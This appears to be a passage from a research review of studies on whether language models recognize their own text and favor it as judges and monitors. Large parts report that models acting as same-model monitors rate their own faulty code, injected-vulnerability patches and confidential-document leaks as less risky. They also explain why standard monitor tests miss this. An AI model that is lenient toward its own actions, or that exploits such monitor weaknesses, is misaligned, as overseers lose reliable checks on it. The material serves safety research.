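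| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | More certain about its own text | Less certain about its own text |
| Preference training on better and worse answers | More certain about its own text | More certain about its own text |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Advantage grows | Advantage grows, and by more |

The base model had no advantage on text it had written itself, so generating a text is not enough to produce the effect. However, a base model's answers may also ramble, which would make them harder to predict.

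The results for the user's turn are more relevant to monitoring, because a monitor normally receives a copy's work as input. In OLMo 3, the effect extended to text in the user's turn only after preference training. But this is one model, and each later version had also had more training, so the comparison can't separate the kind of training from the amount.

### Whether certainty amounts to recognition

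A model could be more certain about its own text without recognizing it. A model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text contains few improbable ones. If a run of probable tokens lowers the entropy of the model's next prediction, its entropy will be low on its own text even if it has no information about the author.

G. and Lindsey found that this accounts for at least part of the effect. Llama's activations encode how low a probability the model had assigned to the latest token. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised entropy, and pushing them toward low surprise lowered it. The base model's entropy also fell after tokens that were less surprising than its predictions implied, so this response to surprise predates post-training.

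In a chat, Llama's entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected, which did not happen on web pages. But this extra drop could be a response to the chat format rather than to who wrote the text.

Llama also read conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or came from Qwen 2.5 3B. Its activations encoded entropy and surprise along almost unrelated directions for the two sources. This difference is harder to explain by format, which was the same for both. But Qwen 2.5 3B is far smaller, so Llama could have been responding to weaker writing. Pushing Llama's activations along the direction that encoded entropy on its own text also barely changed its output, so the model may not use this encoding at all.

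The entropy results show that information related to authorship affects a model's predictions. For the likelihood-ratio argument, they concern only how well a text fits the model's own distribution, not how well it fits another source's.

### How a model decides whether its answer contains a prefill

To study explicit recognition, G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the start of its answer, called a prefill. The model had to answer a question and then state whether its answer began with a prefill.

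The researchers paired open questions, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". When they asked an open question 50 times, the chat model's answers repeated the same topic much more often than the base model's did. They interpret this to mean that the chat model's topic is set before it writes its first word. Starting the answer to the food question with "Haggis is" would then conflict with that topic. In all eight subject areas they tried, the model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when a conflicting opening like this followed the open question than when the same words followed the specific one.

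A mismatch could also lead the model to report a prefill. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

The researchers then altered the model's stored representation of the question. A language model stores internal values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the values for the open question with those for the specific question, without changing any of the words. An answer that began with "Haggis is" now matched the stored question. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

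The researchers also made the model report a prefill that did not exist. They let it answer the open question freely, then replaced the stored question with the one about haggis, so that the food it had chosen no longer matched. This produced a false report in all eight areas, but they tried the replacement at several points, and replacing the values from the first generated token worked in only five.

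Both kinds of change still worked when made just before the model assessed its finished answer. By then the model had already processed the answer, including any effect on entropy, and the change did not alter that processing. The model must therefore have compared the answer with the stored question when it gave its verdict.

G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions encoding entropy and surprise did not change the verdict on its own, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. Explicit recognition in this experiment therefore used a different mechanism from the response to surprise, and one could improve without the other.

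The model may be wrong about why it reached its verdict. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. But in the replacement experiments, a mismatch with the stored question was enough to decide the verdict, even though the style of the answer had not changed.

A copy of the model could make the same comparison if it received the identical conversation, because it would compute the same stored values. But a monitor usually sees the conversation pasted into its own instructions, which would change those values. A monitor that saw only the answer would have no stored question to compare it with.

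### Intended and accidental words in Claude models

Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" also suggests that a model consults its earlier internal state. He repeated it with 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted one-word reply. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so significantly less often when he had added a representation of that word to its activations as it read the sentence.

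Lindsey also added a representation of an unrelated word, to check whether any interference would make the model accept the reply. In another check, he added the matching representation only after the reply, and this did not have a similar effect. Whether the model accepted the reply therefore depended on what its activations contained before the reply appeared.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models, and many of the others showed a smaller one. This is consistent with the effect growing with capability, but Lindsey reports each model's best result over many layers and strengths of intervention. Choosing the best of many noisy results can make a small effect appear where there is none.

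Results were less orderly in a related experiment, in which models had to notice and name a concept that the researcher had added to their activations. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best settings, with no false alarms. Among the other models, success did not closely follow capability. No base model's success rate exceeded its false-alarm rate, so post-training again seems to matter.

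The two abilities depended on different parts of Opus 4.1. Adding a concept affected the model's judgment of its own reply most when Lindsey added it slightly past the middle of the network. The model was best at noticing concepts added about two-thirds of the way through, but adding them there did not affect whether it accepted the reply as intended. Like the results for Llama, this suggests that self-knowledge consists of several separate abilities that may develop at different rates.

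### An internal direction that controls authorship claims

In the prefill experiments, a model judges its own reply within a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery instead studied how Llama 3 8B judges finished texts shown to it afresh. When shown one text at a time, the chat model told its own news summaries from human ones 57.2% of the time in one collection and 61.0% in another. On answers based on Wikipedia articles it scored 52.3%, which was not reliably better than chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on every collection, including the forum posts and other passages from SAD.

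On news summaries, the base model also treated longer texts as someone else's, while the chat model treated them as its own. The base model was using length the wrong way, since its summaries were longer than the human ones. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that post-training may have taught the chat model that it writes at length, which would make its use of length a crude form of self-knowledge.

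Other evidence suggests that Llama had a fixed habit of favoring longer texts, even where this was wrong. In the Wikipedia collection, people's answers were longer than Llama's, and Llama became more accurate after the researchers cut all texts to the same length.

To find out what determined Llama's answers, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that it had classified correctly, each with one text by Llama and one by a person. They averaged the difference in Llama's activations between the two kinds of text to get a direction in its activation space. Adding this direction to the activations near the middle of the network made Llama claim almost any text as its own, while subtracting it made Llama deny writing almost everything. For example, the unaltered model attributed an article about election lawsuits to a journalist, but it answered "I think that I wrote this!" when the researchers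 added the direction.

Removing the direction reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to less than 30%. When the researchers added it only while Llama was reading a text, without changing the activations that produced the answer, Llama became more likely to claim that it had written that text, even when it had to choose between two.

These interventions changed how often Llama claimed authorship regardless of who had written the text, so the direction controls claims more than accuracy. Without the interventions, activation along the direction was only weakly related to correct recognition. For Llama's own passages in the SAD test, its correlation with the probability of claiming authorship was 0.11. For human passages, activation in the opposite direction had a similarly weak correlation with denying authorship. Each correlation explains only 1 to 2% of the variation.

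The base model's activations also differed along this direction between the two kinds of text, but the difference was unrelated to its answers. Pretraining may therefore supply the information, while post-training connects it to answers about authorship. The information may not be specific to Llama, since the researchers derived the direction by comparing Llama's text with human text. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. The direction could simply represent how much a text sounds like an assistant.

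### What outside classifiers can find in activations

The most impressive accuracy from a model's internal activations comes from a classifier trained by researchers. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They ran each model's summaries and the human ones through that model and averaged its activations over all the tokens. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the data to separate the model's summaries from the human ones, and tested it on the rest.

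For comparison, they tried to separate the summaries by perplexity alone, assuming that a model's own summaries should be easier for it to predict than human ones. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random summary by the model ranks above a random human one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
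|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Perplexity worked almost perfectly when the model had the prompt, which included the article, and failed when it did not. Without the prompt, Ministral assigned lower perplexity to human summaries than to its own, possibly because its training data included some of them. A model's probabilities are therefore much less useful to a monitor that has only the answer. The activation classifier worked nearly as well without the prompt.

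These scores do not show that the models could recognize themselves. The classifier learned from thousands of labeled texts, and it may have detected AI writing in general, because Ardoin and colleagues compared each model's unaltered text only with human text. The scores are also too close to 100% to reveal a trend with size. The classifier separated the texts almost perfectly even when it used the 1-billion-parameter model's activations, although G. and Lindsey found almost no entropy advantage in models of about 2 billion parameters. The information an outside classifier can extract from a model is therefore a poor guide to what affects the model's own predictions.

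Models find it harder to distinguish their own text from other models' text. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. When shown one text at a time, the models had an average accuracy between 39% and 49%. The researchers then identified the directions along which each model's activations varied most when it read its own text, and did the same for other authors' text. They classified each new text by which set of directions its activations matched better, and pushed the model's final activations toward the corresponding answer.

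Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. The classifier was 98% to 99% accurate at distinguishing Qwen's and DeepSeek's text from human text, but only 60% to 86% accurate at distinguishing between two of the three models. Since the push largely determined each model's answer, these figures measure the classifier's accuracy rather than any new ability in the model.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the original failure to information lost when a model converts its final activations into token probabilities. A simpler explanation is that a yes-or-no answer depends only on the direction in those activations that separates "yes" from "no", while information about authorship may lie along other directions.

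A better test of self-recognition would train the same kind of classifier on the activations of several equally capable models as they read the same texts. If Qwen's activations identified Qwen's text no better than the other models' activations did, the classifier would probably be using clues that any capable model encodes.

### Information that a model does not report

A model can clearly encode information about authorship and still fail to use it in its answers. But encoding it requires little ability, because activations represent a text's words, and the words often identify the kind of author. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared classifiers trained on models' activations with classifiers that only counted words and word pairs. Both had to tell human from AI text in German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The word-counting classifiers did at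 least as well as those trained on activations.

The models' answers were much worse than either. Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Many gave the same final answer almost every time, so he measured how strongly each favored "AI" over "human" for every text. In the newspaper articles, a typical activation classifier ranked a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one about 97% of the time. The post-trained Qwen3 8B did so about 24% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, so it systematically treated signs of human writing as signs of AI.

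Post-training lowered this accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from about 88% to 68%. In the models with published intermediate versions, most of the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the same stage at which implicit recognition first appeared in OLMo 3 32B. The studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that training can strengthen a model's internal response to its own text without improving its answers about authorship. Placing 16 labeled examples in the prompt improved most models' answers, so some of the errors came from inaccurate expectations about how AI text looks.

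Laubrock also reports a pilot test with newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages but identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI text, respectively. Their confidence ratings were more informative than their verdicts. Opus 4.6's ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The range was 63% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and only 20% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. All four models judged the same messages, so differences in their own writing can't explain the gap between larger and smaller models. However, the test asked about AI text in general, so a model could do well without recognizing its own writing.

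Yuchen Li, Nguyen Tran and colleagues provide the best causal evidence that a model must read out its internal information to recognize its own messages. They tested 25 open models by putting the same text in the assistant's, the user's or the system's turn and asking who had written it. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant's version differed from those for the other versions, but only seven of these models correctly answered that the message was their own. None of the 12 models without this difference did so. The researchers also altered the activations in six models. When they gave the assistant's message the activation values of a user's message, the models almost stopped claiming they had written it. The reverse change made the models more likely to claim a user's message as their own.

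These models were recognizing the label on the assistant's turn, because the text in that turn did not have to be their own. Size only partly predicted which models had this ability. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the internal difference in every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion did not show it.

A model might also act on information it doesn't report. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, the ability to detect a prefill was almost unrelated to the tendency to abandon the position the prefill argued for, with a correlation of 0.08. Foreign style mainly affected whether a model reported the prefill, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model abandoned its position. But a model may do that because it still holds its usual preference, which does not prove that it recognized the inserted text as someone else's.

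## Experiments that train models to recognize their own text

Training a model to recognize its own text helps show what it lacked before. If thousands of examples barely help, the model may be unable to detect its own style. If a few dozen are enough, it could probably already tell the texts apart and only needed to learn which were its own. Experiments so far mostly support the second explanation, which makes it more plausible that a model could pick up the skill without anyone intending it.

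### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries, training each model to answer with the number of the summary it had written. They used up to 500 examples from either XSUM or CNN/DailyMail, then tested the model on new articles from both. They also asked the model which summary it preferred. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, was easier to read or had more vowels.

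The table shows GPT-3.5's average score for choosing its own summary when asked which one it wrote and which one it preferred.

| Training | XSUM: wrote | XSUM: preferred | CNN/DailyMail: wrote | CNN/DailyMail: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 58.2% | 48.1% | 43.1% |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 89.6% | 89.8% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Recognition, on CNN/DailyMail | 76.4% | 78.7% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
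| Length, on CNN/DailyMail | 57.4% | 57.2% | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| Vowel count, on CNN/DailyMail | 60.8% | 58.6% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

GPT-3.5 learned the task well, and training on one collection helped it with the other. The results for Llama 2 are less clear. The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy, but Llama 2's average scores after 500 examples ranged from 45.4% to 79.3%. Even excluding the pairs on which it reversed its choice when the order changed, its best accuracy was only 89%.

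The models' preference for their own summaries rose as they got better at recognizing them, and Panickssery and colleagues argue that the recognition caused the preference. The control models showed the same relationship, which the researchers take as evidence against other explanations.

But the controls also support a simpler explanation, that recognition training could have taught the models one way of comparing summaries, which they then used for questions about both authorship and preference. After learning to count vowels, GPT-3.5 chose its own CNN/DailyMail summary about 17% of the time on both questions, apparently because it compared the summaries the same way each time. The two questions had similar wording and the same two possible answers. Some training runs were so narrow that the models' new summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2".

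GPT-3.5 also got better at recognizing its own summaries when shown one text at a time, mainly when the other summaries were written by humans. After training on CNN/DailyMail pairs, its recognition score on XSUM rose from 58.1% to 89.2% against human summaries. The score rose only from 50.0% to 53.9% against GPT-4 summaries, but from 50.5% to 69.1% against those of Claude 2, which had supplied no training examples. The training therefore taught GPT-3.5 something about other chatbots in general, but very little about how its summaries differ from those of a stronger model by the same developer.

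### Training on a hundred examples

St. Amand and colleagues trained three newer open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 30B. Each training run used one test format and one subject, with 80 examples for training and 20 for checking progress. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, then measured how accuracy changed on formats and subjects the model had not trained on.

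| Test the model had not trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user's turn | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single texts, user's turn | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs, assistant's turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Single texts, assistant's turn | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Chatbot conversations | +15 | +30 | +18 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |

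The changes are in percentage points. For the four formats, the models had trained on chatbot conversations in other formats, and for the four subjects, they had trained on pairs from other subjects.

Average accuracy rose in every row, but the three models differ so much that the averages are a poor guide to how a fourth would do. GPT-OSS 20B gained almost nothing on new formats, though it did better on most new subjects. St. Amand and colleagues single out code as the weakest subject, but on average these three models gained no more on summaries than on code.

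Qwen's largest gain, 56 points, reflects its low starting point as much as what it learned. It must have begun at 44% or lower, so before training it picked the rival's answers more often than its own. Training could help simply by reversing which style the model identified as its own. This fits evidence that models often encode information about authorship internally without using it in their answers.

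Its losses may have the opposite cause. In a separate run, the researchers trained Qwen to claim answers written by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The share it claimed on sensitive questions rose by 95 percentage points, so it had claimed at most 5% before. If the other tests also used GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen was already at least 95% accurate on this subject and had almost no room to improve. The task was probably easy because GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of these questions.

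### Trained models as judges

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether the training affected a realistic use by having the trained models judge answers to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. Each judge ranked answers from several models, including those its base model had written before the training.

The effect was largest after training on pairs of chatbot answers in the user's turn, the condition most like the judging task. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own text an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. After training on single texts in the user's turn, the increases were 0.14 and 0.37 places, respectively. Other kinds of training had weaker and less consistent effects.

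After training, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower than before in five of seven conditions. But when asked to pick the better of two answers, it chose its own 31 percentage points more often than it had before. The researchers suggest that the lower rankings may be noise, or that a model this small has trouble applying a two-way choice to a ranking.

Research on a related skill supports the second explanation. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict aspects of their own behavior. All three methods that included supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's performance on a broad set of tests, while all three that used only reinforcement learning improved it. The paper attributes the failures to fine-tuning that limits a model to one form of answer. The recognition tests by St. Amand and colleagues all required a single-digit answer, so they would not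 have exposed this problem, but a ranking task could.

The AlpacaEval results also do not show that the judges became less accurate. The researchers did not check the rankings against an independent standard, and a judge that had underrated its own answers would become more accurate by ranking them higher.

### Teaching a model to claim another model's text

A trained judge might favor its own text because it recognizes the text as its own, or because training made it more sensitive to differences in style. To separate these possibilities, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to give the wrong answer about authorship. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text as its own, and Qwen learned to claim GPT-OSS 120B's.

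If preference depends on which text a model identifies as its own, the preference should move to the new target, and it did. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's text up by 1.14 ranks, more than it had moved its own text after ordinary recognition training. Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's text up by 0.33 ranks.

This suggests that a model's preference depends on which text it believes it wrote, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The training rewarded GPT-OSS 20B for choosing Qwen's style, and the model may have kept choosing that style when ranking answers, without any belief about who wrote them. GPT-3.5 did something similar after learning to count vowels. A useful control would train a model on the same pairs with the same correct answers, but ask a question unrelated to authorship, such as which text came from folder A. If the model's rankings shifted just as much, we could explain the result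 without beliefs about authorship.

An experiment without training gives more direct evidence of how apparent authorship affects a model's preference. Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 73% with correct labels and 32% with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, the score fell only from 94% to 89%, and Llama 2's score hardly changed on either dataset. Apparent authorship can therefore change a model's preference considerably, but it does not always do so.

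### Whether the skill could arise by accident

St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might acquire a bias toward their own text incidentally, through post-training on related tasks. Their results make this possible, since self-recognition can improve with 80 examples and carry over to new settings. A skill that needed millions of examples or a special design would be unlikely to develop by accident.

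However, every training run in their study used questions about authorship. Moving from one such question to another is a much smaller step than moving to one from ordinary work, such as fixing a program or grading an essay. Each model also received about 100 updates devoted entirely to recognition, from 20 passes through 80 examples in batches of 16. Post-training may contain some equally useful examples, but they are mixed with a vast amount of other material.

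In their control runs, Panickssery and colleagues trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship, which is closer to how self-recognition might arise by accident. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the more readable CNN/DailyMail summary raised its recognition score on that collection from 48.1% to 61.7%, while training it to choose by vowels or length lowered the score by about 30 points. Ordinary training can evidently change these scores a great deal, but the direction depends on whether the rewarded trait is more common in the model's own writing.

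Evidence from existing models is mixed. OLMo 3 developed implicit recognition during ordinary post-training. But if post-training often produced explicit recognition too, newer models should do increasingly well against rivals with the same Elo score, and St. Amand and colleagues' estimates show almost no such trend.

Researchers could test whether models accidentally learn to recognize their own text. They would train one copy of a model on tasks that might teach recognition, such as grading a mixture of its own and other models' answers, or continuing work from its own notes. They would train a second copy on the same tasks with none of its own text. If only the first copy became better at answering questions about authorship, the case for accidental learning would be much stronger.

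Bai and colleagues expect that reliable self-recognition will need more deliberate changes. They propose giving models persistent memory, or adding a component that predicts from a model's internal states which model it is. They also suggest a training objective that contrasts a model's own outputs with those of others, and training data that records who wrote each text. They based these proposals on the failures of the ten models they tested, and did not try any of the methods.

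The later training results suggest that models don't need a new architecture, since standard fine-tuning was enough to improve accuracy. But the results support Bai and colleagues' view that models need suitable data, because the models improved after training on labeled examples of their own and other text. A model with persistent memory of its past outputs could look up whether it wrote something, even if it couldn't recognize its own style.

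### Training recognition away

Training can also accidentally remove a model's ability to recognize its own text. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or unpopular artistic tastes. They tested GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. In all but one combination of model and material, this training reduced the model's accuracy at recognizing its own news summaries to about chance. Later stages of training may therefore remove an ability the model had earlier, although these materials are not typical of post-training.

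Tagade and colleagues then tried to remove recognition. They trained models to pick which of two summaries they had written, but assigned the "correct" answer at random. Qwen and Seed became more misaligned with this training, whether it came before or after the harmful material, than with the harmful material alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them.

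They conclude that a stable sense of identity helps keep a model aligned. Another explanation is that training on random answers damages the model in general. A comparison with a model trained on random answers to an unrelated question, such as which summary is longer, would help separate the two explanations.

Training a model to answer randomly may also leave its ability to recognize its own text intact. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 this way, it scored exactly 50%, but only because it chose by position on every pair. A score of 50% after such training would do little to reassure a developer worried about a monitor that recognizes its copies.

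Training models to recognize their own text had some benefits. Tagade and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 2,000 examples of its own summaries paired with Claude's before exposing it to the artistic tastes. Of four kinds of preparatory training, only this one reduced all four measures of misalignment. When used after the exposure to reduce misalignment, it worked about as well as training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge, but on Qwen it was the least effective. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) also reports that the method underperformed when every method had the same budget, though that comparison used summaries of only 500 articles.

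A developer who wants a fairer judge can disguise the texts instead of training the model. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) focuses on cases in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. In an example with DeepSeek-V3, paraphrasing reversed this preference. But without clues such as word choice, a judge could still identify its own answer when the two answers expressed different opinions.

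## Models that review their own work, and what this means for same-model monitors

A developer who uses a copy of a model to monitor it can ask for a verdict in the conversation where the model did the work, or paste the work into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that this choice affects the verdict far more than telling the monitor whose work it is judging. Models often rated their own faulty code and risky actions more favorably in the original conversation than when the same material was pasted into a new one.

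### The same action in three settings

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three ways:

- In a fresh context, a user's message presents the action as an unlabeled proposal and asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model takes the action and rates it within a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.

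The paper reports results for ten models but names eleven, from small open models to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced most of them.

The code-correctness task used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the benchmark's tests checked whether the patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

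For the code-risk task, the researchers added comments to the project files. These comments appeared to come from the maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as insecure ways of running system commands. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model followed the comments. The model then rated the security risk of its patch and decided whether to approve it.

Two further tasks involved using a computer. One had 200 prepared scenarios, half of which included phishing or scam emails. In the other, a model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

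### How far the ratings moved

In a fresh context, the monitor separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.99, so it rated a random working patch above a random failing one 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the monitor put 11% of pairs in the wrong order, and to 0.92 in the previous-turn format, where it put 8% in the wrong order.

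These figures are for a single monitor, not an average over all the models, and the paper is inconsistent about which monitor it was. In the text, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a chart caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. The drop holds either way because it compares formats on a model's own patches.

Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the two groups moved closer together and no passing mark could separate them as well as before. If every rating had risen by two points, a developer could have corrected for it by raising the passing mark by two points.

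In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the unsafe comments. All the patches in this test contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a mistake.

In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when it had just sent the document itself. Such reversals were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. A reversal this large would get past any threshold a developer might choose. An earlier workshop abstract from the same project, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a milder shift in a more ordinary case. Models rated clicking a phishing link 20% less risky after researchers forced them to do it than when they judged the click in isolation.

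Telling models outright who had written a text had little effect on their judgments in two studies. Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Across these conditions, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on the ten-point scale. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models judged medical answers, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the judges' bias toward their own answers by only about 8%. However, swapping the authorship labels greatly changed GPT-4's preferences on one of the two sets of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used.

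More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and the bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning but showed no consistent change. They suggest it may have weakened because the interface removes a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the action no longer follows from its context as it did when the model produced it.

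### Why tests on other models' outputs missed the bias

Developers typically test a monitor by measuring how well it separates good actions from bad ones in a fixed set. This lets every monitor judge the same examples. But other models or people produced most of those examples, even if the developer pastes them into the assistant's turn to imitate self-review.

Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format when a monitor reviews another model's patches. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the format doesn't matter, then deploy a monitor whose AUROC on its own patches is 0.89 or 0.92.

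If the chart caption is right, the two results in that comparison come from different monitors, which weakens it. Better evidence comes from tests in which many models rated each other's patches. Ratings rose most when the model giving the rating had also written the patch, and often hardly at all otherwise. *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, adds that models showed little systematic leniency toward their own patches in a fresh context. Leniency was therefore strongest when the conversation presented the work as the model's own and the model had in fact written it.

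This pattern answers one objection to the study. A commenter on the post asked how much of the effect came from the events leading up to the action, which remain in the original conversation. In the code-risk task, for instance, the unsafe comments could still influence a model when it rates its patch in that conversation. But the same influence should also raise its ratings of another model's patch in the same position, and those ratings often did not rise.

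It also suggests that a model's judgment can depend on who wrote a text even when the model cannot report who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognize their own answers "in some way". The implicit recognition that G. and Lindsey measured could explain this, although no experiment has connected the two. Or models may be lenient toward anything in the assistant's turn unless its style seems out of place. Both explanations require some sensitivity to authorship.

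Tests on other models' outputs sometimes detect the bias. Ratings shifted considerably in the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, even though no model had written the actions. On essays that the models had not written, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models became harsher. A developer who tests a monitor on text it did not write could find leniency, no effect or unusual strictness, and none of these results would reliably predict how the monitor treats its own work.

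The study has other limits. Only the code-correctness task had an objective standard for both good and bad actions. The tasks were also short, whereas a real agent might take hundreds of steps before a review. One commenter pointed out that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which raises doubts about how well the ratings measure quality across authors.

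### Small word changes

Moving text to a fresh context removes the sign that the assistant wrote it, but leaves the wording unchanged. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested how much the wording matters by changing two words at a time.

Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and explain their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, where exactly one was correct. A separate model replaced two words in the judging model's own answer with synonyms. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality.

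The table shows the accuracy of four of the judges, counting only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. A judge that always favored itself would score 0%.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Recognition of own answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
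| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

As a control, judges that had not written the answers evaluated the same edited versions, and they changed their verdicts much less. A loss of quality therefore cannot explain the result, and the edits must have affected something specific to how a judge evaluates its own text.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits worked by making the text harder to recognize. The table only partly supports this, because Mistral's accuracy rose the most while its recognition, already very low, hardly changed. Its judgments may have depended on familiarity instead. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own word choices are especially predictable to it, so replacing them with synonyms would make the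 answer less familiar, especially to the model that wrote it. That could reduce favoritism without changing the model's judgment of who wrote the answer.

The researchers tried a larger edit, having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This backfired, increasing self-recognition and making judges more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Once the styles matched, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which was usually their own.

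### How much favoritism remains after a control

A judge model may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favors that answer just as often, it is a poor judge of the question but not necessarily biased toward itself.

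Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Mahbub and Feng's setup, before any word changes, a significant bias remained for one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, which favored its own wrong answer 6.5 percentage points more often than another model's. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior ones.

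The remaining bias may nonetheless grow with model size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it increased with size in all three families tested:

| Family and sizes | Extra preference for own wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1, 19.3 |
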